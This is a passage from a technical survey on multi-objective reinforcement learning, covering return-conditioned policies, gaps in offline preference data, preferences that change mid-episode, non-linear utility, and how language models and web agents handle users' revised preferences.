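A user who enters a target freely has no such protection. Suppose the user asks the walking robot for 10 in speed and 9 in energy saving over ten steps, and it starts by sprinting, which earns 1 for speed and 0.2 for energy saving per step. After five steps it still has to earn 5 for speed and 8 for energy saving. Its most energy-efficient gait, the stroll, earns only 0.9 for energy saving per step, so the robot can earn at most 4.5 of the 8 in the five steps left. The remaining target is further from anything in the training data than the original was,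 and the network may produce a gait that is worse than both the sprint and the stroll.

### Lucky episodes

Imitation of returns has another weakness in random environments, where an episode's return may reflect luck. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut across ice. One time in 20 it slides safely across and earns (10, 9), and otherwise it falls and earns nothing. In every recorded episode with a return of (10, 9), the robot took the shortcut, so a network given (10, 9) as its target return chooses the shortcut too. Its average return is (0.5, 0.45), far below that of either ordinary gait.

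More data would not correct this. A perfectly trained network chooses each action with probability proportional to how often it appears in the data times how often it led to the requested return. Since only the shortcut ever leads to (10, 9), the network always picks it, however unlikely it is to work. The user wanted the action that makes this return most likely or gives the best average, but the network predicts which action the agent took when this return occurred.

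A lucky episode can also distort the list of returns from which the user chooses. The lucky (10, 9) dominates both the sprint and the stroll, so a Pareto Conditioned Network would treat it as the best available return, start exploring from it, and rank the other two lower when deciding which episodes to keep. Labeling steps with an estimated average return would avoid the problem, but this requires a critic, which the method was designed not to need.

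Rewards-in-Context mostly avoids this problem. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so a high score is due to the text rather than chance. The problem could return in longer conversations, where the outcome also depends on how the user happens to reply.

### Offline data with missing preferences

Offline agents learn only from recorded behavior, so gaps in the recorded preferences matter more for them. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, collected 1.8 million episodes from policies trained for different preference vectors on six simulated-robot tasks. Their Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents receive a preference vector w and a target return, and learn to predict the recorded actions.

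Zhu and colleagues' agents learn which returns go with which preferences, and use the result as the target return. They found that setting the target to the highest return in the data on every objective led to behavior unlike anything in the data, because the objectives compete and no episode can reach all the maxima at once. They also attached the preference w to every state, action and return, because the model tended to ignore it when they supplied it as a separate item in the input sequence.

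On HalfCheetah, the better of the two designs had a hypervolume of 5.78 million, against 5.79 million for the policies that produced the data. But on Walker2D, a version without the preference w as an input scored almost as well as the version with it, 5.10 million against 5.14 million. The hypervolume therefore doesn't show that the agent learned to use its preference.

The dataset comes with three spreads of preferences, from uniform to narrow, so that researchers can test preferences missing from training. Zhu and colleagues expect the narrowest to be the hardest, but their main comparisons use the widest, as does the comparison in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). These results therefore mostly concern preferences that the data cover well.

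Even the widest spread of training preferences leaves some vectors out. In Hopper, where the objectives are running and jumping, Zhu and colleagues exclude a preference for running alone because the robot can't run without leaving the ground. But a zero weight on jumping means only that jumping earns no credit, so (1, 0) is a valid request for the fastest run, however much jumping that involves. A user may well enter it, and the agent will have no recorded example to follow.

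*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) directly tests the effect of gaps in the training preferences. It compares complete data with "shattered" data, which lack some regions of preference, and "narrow" data, which cover a limited range. In its Hopper example, one of Zhu and colleagues' designs left clear gaps in the Pareto front in the regions missing from the shattered data.

A gap in the training preferences is hardest to handle when the best behavior changes within it. Suppose the data show the walking robot strolling at speed weights up to 0.4 and sprinting from 0.8 upward, and a user enters 0.6. Strolling is better at that weight, because its recorded return is 7.2 and the sprint's is 6.8. But an agent that imitates the recorded behavior for each w doesn't compare these returns, so it may switch gaits at the wrong weight or produce a clumsy mixture of the two.

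MODULI generates a plan of future states with a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a plan. A second network, the slider, learns how plans change as w changes. For a preference missing from the data, MODULI starts from one that the data cover and uses the slider to shift the plan in the learned direction. Yuan and colleagues report that this filled the gaps in the front and extended it beyond the data. The method should work best where behavior changes gradually with w, because a direction learned from one kind of behavior, such as walking, contains little information about a very different kind, such as sprinting.

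Yuan and colleagues also replace the single highest return for each objective with a value that depends on the preference. One version trains a network to predict this value from the non-dominated episodes. The other looks it up among episodes with similar preferences, assuming that similar preferences usually lead to similar behavior. This assumption fails at a switching point. Near a speed weight of 0.64, the neighboring episodes include both sprints and strolls, so if the method takes the highest value of each objective separately, the target is again (10, 9).

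### Exploring before any preference is known

The strongest guarantee for unseen preferences comes from theory. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study an agent that explores without any preference and must afterwards serve whatever w a customer chooses. They prove that, with high probability, it can then find a policy whose weighted return is within ε of the best possible, for every w. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is

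min(d, S) · H³SA / ε²,

where d is the number of objectives, S the number of states, A the number of actions available in each state, and H the number of steps in an episode. With 3 objectives, 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of at most 1 takes on the order of 1.2 million episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many. No algorithm can improve on this by much more than a factor of H.

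The formula contains no term for how unusual the preference is, so it gives the same result for a preference that puts all its weight on one objective as for one that weights them equally. The method works for the same reason as relabeling: changing w doesn't change what actions do. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and gives itself a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Once it has good estimates of where every action leads, it can calculate the best policy for any w from the known rewards. The same calculation would work for a new objective if someone supplied its reward for every state and action.

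Wu and colleagues prove that an agent's average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero as it gains experience, even if an adversary chooses the preferences of the customers who arrive during learning. In their simulation, a single policy chosen with hindsight kept falling short at a constant rate because no one policy suited all the customers.

Neither guarantee applies to the neural networks in this field. A simulated humanoid's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never visits exactly the same state twice, and visit counts provide no useful information. The number of states in the formula is then infinite, which makes the bound useless. A network has to estimate an action's effect in a new state from its effects in similar states, and the proof doesn't limit the error in that estimate.

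The guarantee also depends on computing a new policy for each w. A preference-conditioned network instead produces its actions directly from w, using patterns learned from the preferences in training. Even if it explored every state thoroughly, it could still behave badly at a preference that was rare in training.

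## Preferences that change during an episode

An operator may want to change w while the agent is working, for example when a robot's battery runs low halfway through a delivery. A preference-conditioned policy takes w as input at every step, so it can accept a new one at any time. But as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note, training typically draws one w per episode and keeps it fixed. An agent that follows every fixed preference well can still respond badly when w changes mid-episode.

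### What training leaves out

Suppose the walking robot is sprinting at a speed weight of 0.9 when the operator lowers the weight to 0.2. In training, the robot strolled whenever the weight was 0.2, so it rarely had to slow down from a sprint at that weight. It may stumble when the weight changes, even though it can both sprint and stroll.

A policy that learned the best action for every combination of state and w would not have this problem, because how the robot reached a state doesn't affect what it should do next. But PPO trains the policy on each state only under the w that led to it. An off-policy algorithm can pair a stored state with any other w, so it can train on the missing combinations.

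Memory can cause a different failure. Many policies contain a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. If w never changes within a training episode, a policy that reads w once and stores it gets the same reward as a policy that reads w at every step. Training therefore does not favor either policy, but the first continues to follow the old preference after a switch.

### Slow adaptation and lost opportunity

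Some choices can't be undone, however well the agent responds to a new preference. Suppose a vehicle starts with 10 units of fuel, each of which lasts 10 km at an economical speed. It uses 8 units driving fast, as requested, and then the operator asks for range instead. The remaining 2 units can take it at most another 20 km. Even if the agent follows the new preference perfectly, it looks poor compared with the 100 km it could have covered on a full tank.

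In a simulator, a developer can separate the causes by saving the state at the switch and restarting from it. These are invented results:

| Run under the new preference | Distance |
|---|---|
| Best possible, from a full tank | 100 km |
| Best possible, from the state at the switch | 20 km |
| Agent from the state at the switch, with its memory cleared | 17 km |
| Agent as it is | 15 km |

Of the 85 km shortfall, 80 km is lost opportunity. Another 3 km comes from handling an unfamiliar state badly, and 2 km from the old preference in the agent's memory. Better training could recover only those last 5 km. The best possible result is usually unknown, but an agent trained specifically on the new preference from such states could be used to estimate it.

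### Changing prices in Minecart

In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli introduced the dynamic-weights setting, in which w changes over time. Their method was practical only for small problems. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to neural networks that learn from images. The agent keeps learning while the preferences change, so it must learn new preferences quickly without forgetting old ones.

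The conditioned network takes an image and the preference w as inputs and estimates each action's return on each objective. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted estimate. The network trains on each stored step under two preferences, the current w and one drawn at random from earlier ones. It therefore also learns about states the agent reached under a different preference.

After a long period under one preference, an ordinary replay buffer contains almost only behavior suited to that preference. Abels and colleagues therefore reserve half of the buffer for older episodes whose returns differ from one another. They keep or discard whole episodes, because a reward at the end of an episode is hard to learn from if the steps leading to it are missing.

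The test environment was Minecart, a game in which a cart digs ore at five mines and sells it at its base. The objectives are the amounts of two ores sold and the fuel used, and w represents the prices of the ores and fuel. Seven policies are optimal in different regions of w, including one in which the cart never leaves the base because fuel is too expensive.

In one test, w changed suddenly to a new random value every 50,000 steps. In the other, w moved in a straight line toward a random target over 10 episodes and then toward another. Abels and colleagues measured regret, the best possible weighted return for w minus the agent's weighted return, so lower is better. The table gives the average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps.

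| Agent | Sudden, ordinary replay | Sudden, diverse replay | Gradual, ordinary replay | Gradual, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without w | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Several saved networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned, trained on current w | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Conditioned, trained on random past w | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Conditioned, trained on both | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

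When prices changed suddenly, the network trained only on the current w tended to forget earlier preferences, and diverse replay helped every agent. When prices changed gradually, the buffer already held varied experience, so diverse replay made little difference to the conditioned networks. The agent with several saved networks did badly because none of the networks had enough time to learn. The network without w settled on a single policy for all prices. Only the conditioned network trained on both preferences, with diverse replay, came close to the lowest regret whether prices changed suddenly or gradually.

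These results mainly concern changes between episodes. The algorithm reads w at every step, so a change could fall within an episode, but Abels and colleagues don't say whether any did. The sudden changes came once every 50,000 steps, so each could interrupt at most one episode. Their regret measure also compares each episode's return with the best return for a single w.

That measure would be misleading for a change in the middle of an episode. The cart holds 1.5 units of ore, and the agent cannot empty it at a mine. If the cart holds 1.2 units of one ore when that ore loses its value, it has room for only 0.3 units of the other. Regret under the new prices would count the wasted space against the agent, although loading that ore was right at the time. Because the agent was still learning, regret in these tests also includes the time it took to learn new behavior, as well as any delay in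 switching to behavior it already knew.

### A switch in Tetris and a changing walking command

After training their conditioned Tetris agent, De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed w within an episode. For the first 500 of 1,000 steps, w gave equal weight to dropping pieces quickly and clearing several lines at once, and none to rotating pieces. It then put all the weight on rotation. The agent began to rotate pieces much more often, but the rewards took a short time to reflect the change. The researchers attribute this lag to the policy's recurrent layer.

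The researchers present this single episode, about a minute of play, as a qualitative example. It shows that a switch can work without retraining, but not how often it works or how long the lag usually lasts. Clearing the recurrent layer's memory at the switch would test their explanation.

The direction of the switch probably also made it easy. Rotating a piece earns an immediate reward and requires little preparation, but clearing several lines depends on how the agent has stacked earlier pieces. A switch from rotation to clearing lines could therefore leave the agent with a bad stack to repair. A fuller test would include switches in both directions.

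Huang and colleagues tested a different kind of change in an experiment they call reactive steering. Their simulated humanoid received a new walking direction and target speed every 4 to 7 seconds, so once or twice in each 10-second episode. Its style preference w stayed the same, so the experiment tests whether the humanoid keeps following w while its task changes, which is easier than following a new w.

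The table compares reactive steering with the earlier MimicKit experiment, in which the target speed changed but the direction did not.

| Objectives combined at | Self-responsiveness, fixed direction | Self-responsiveness, changing direction | Rank Accuracy, fixed direction | Rank Accuracy, changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.510 | 0.479 | 0.924 | 0.966 |
| Advantages | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.937 | 0.971 |
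| Losses | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.937 | 0.975 |

The robot responded to its style preferences almost as strongly when the direction changed, and it ordered them more reliably. It fell in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases with every method. Huang and colleagues caution that the task reward and the robot's inputs also differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing direction. They leave preferences that change during an episode to future work.

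### Changing w during training

The humanoid trained with changing commands throughout, which suggests varying w during training too. If w changes at random points in training episodes, the agent encounters the unfamiliar combinations of state and preference, and a policy that relies only on the first w receives less reward. How much less depends on how the algorithm weights later rewards.

One option is to weight each reward by the w in force when it arrives. The agent then has a reason to prepare for future preferences. Suppose a unit of fuel is worth 1 if the vehicle spends it on speed now. If the vehicle saves it, the fuel is worth 3 if the request later switches to range and nothing otherwise. Saving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a switch is above one in three. An agent trained with frequent switches may therefore drive slowly even when w puts all the weight on speed. That is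 sensible if real operators switch as often as in training, but to an operator who never switches, the agent seems to disobey.

Another option is to weight all later rewards by the current w. The software that de las Heras Molins and colleagues released would do this, because it stores w for each step and uses it to combine that step's advantages. The agent then has no reason to save fuel for a different request, but its estimates of future returns depend on what it does under later preferences. Suppose an action makes the robot faster only if it keeps pursuing speed for the next 200 steps. If w has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step, it stays the same for 200 steps only 13 percent of the time, so training will undervalue the action. Changing w less often reduces this problem but gives the agent less practice at switching.

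Off-policy learning can avoid the conflict. The update that Abels and colleagues use estimates the value of the next state as though the chosen w will not change, regardless of which preference the agent was following when it recorded the step. Training episodes could therefore include preference switches without changing what w means. The estimates might still be poor for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state.

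It is still unclear how large the drawbacks of resampling are in practice. In Snake, de las Heras Molins and colleagues end training episodes early, at slightly random times, so that the agent gets new preferences more often without any change during an episode. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a controller network to produce a new preference for each cooperating agent at every step, and training weights that agent's credit by the same preference. But the controller chooses preferences that suit the agent's situation, which is different from obeying a user who may change them at an awkward moment.

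A developer can also limit how quickly w changes. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot carrying loose, stacked loads. The method trains a preference-conditioned policy, freezes it, and then trains a second network to adjust w. To avoid unstable switching, the second network updates w less often than the policy acts and receives a penalty proportional to the squared change in w. Moving from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.8) in one step gives a squared change of 0.5, while five equal steps give a total of 0.1. The penalty is weaker when the robot's commands or posture change rapidly, which lets w change faster.

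The same approach could smooth an operator's requests, but it slows the response by design. The delay may be acceptable for a change of walking style but not for an urgent request to put safety first.

### When the agent must know what it has already earned

With a weighted sum, an agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected. If g is the return so far and f is the return still to come, the total is w·g + w·f. No later action can change w·g, so the agent only has to maximize w·f.

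This is no longer true if the user's satisfaction, or utility, is a non-linear function of the returns. Suppose it equals the lower of the two returns, speed and energy saving. Halfway through an episode, the robot may have earned (5, 1) or (1, 5). To raise the lower return, it should save energy in the first case and go faster in the second. The robot's position and w may be identical in both cases, so a policy that receives only those inputs can't choose correctly in both. It also needs the rewards collected so far, known as the accrued reward.

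*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three employees who rotate among tasks that expose them to toxic substances. Each employee's utility for the month falls along an S-shaped curve as their total dose rises, reaching 0.5 at a dose of 400. Another 50 lowers the utility from 0.73 to 0.50 for an employee who has already received 350, but only from 0.018 to 0.007 for one who has received 600. The best assignment for tomorrow therefore depends on everyone's dose so far. The immediate effects of exposure have a separate utility curve, which depends only on that day's dose.

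*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that non-linear utility is also incompatible with the Bellman equation, which many algorithms use to train their critics, because returns no longer add up step by step. Hayes and colleagues describe Expected Utility Policy Gradient, an algorithm that instead adds the accrued reward to the future return from simulated episodes and applies the utility function to the total. Pareto Conditioned Networks keep a similar record by subtracting each reward from the return they still have to obtain.

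When utility is non-linear, it also matters whether a new preference applies to the whole episode or only to the rest of it. Suppose the robot has earned (5, 1) when the operator asks for balance. The robot should save energy until the two returns are equal if the request covers the whole episode, but pursue both equally if it covers only the rest. Both readings lead to the same action under a weighted sum, but under non-linear utility the developer has to choose one and tell the operator.

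### Revised preferences in conversation

In a conversation, the transcript acts as the memory. If a user first asks for detailed answers and later for brief ones, the model's input may still contain the old request and the detailed answers that followed it.

Models can follow a new preference even when it directly contradicts an earlier one. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, a 2025 benchmark of preference following, placed two conflicting preferences in one conversation and tested whether models followed the later one. They followed it better than when the other preference was about an unrelated topic.

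Models have more trouble when the user does not state the new preference. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), one simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the change in her preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. Every question offers five responses, and if the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference.

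If errors were spread evenly among the wrong options, models would choose the outdated response in 25 percent of their wrong answers. The average across 25 models was 29.2 percent, and every model exceeded the even share. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate, answered 52.1 percent of questions about changed preferences correctly and chose the outdated response in 31.1 percent of its errors, so it followed the old preference on roughly 15 percent of all questions about changed preferences.

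Changes in preference explain only part of the difficulty, since models were on average 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Accuracy is also low by design, because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversation history.

In a further test with 200 questions, Li and colleagues separated finding the evidence from drawing the right conclusion. They gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each change. The models answered 27 and 58 percent correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong and Gemini 4 Argon about a third. The models had evidently failed to infer the new preference from the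 event, although a majority of three human annotators inferred it in 87 percent of 60 sampled questions.

Using a standard keyword search to find relevant passages in the history lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1 to 42.2 percent. A message about a new job doesn't mention discussion styles, so a search based on the user's question tends to miss it. *STALE* (2026) tests a related ability, detecting when later information invalidates something a model remembers about a user.

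Revisions are harder to handle when the model has already acted. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents that carry out long tasks on websites while users add, revise or withdraw requests. Six strong models had difficulty adapting both effectively and efficiently. The agents' actions have lasting effects on the sites, so following a new request may require undoing earlier work. If a user asks for a red jacket after the agent has ordered a blue one, the agent should cancel the first order as well as place the second. If the shop doesn't allow cancellations, the agent has lost the chance to fully satisfy the revised preference.
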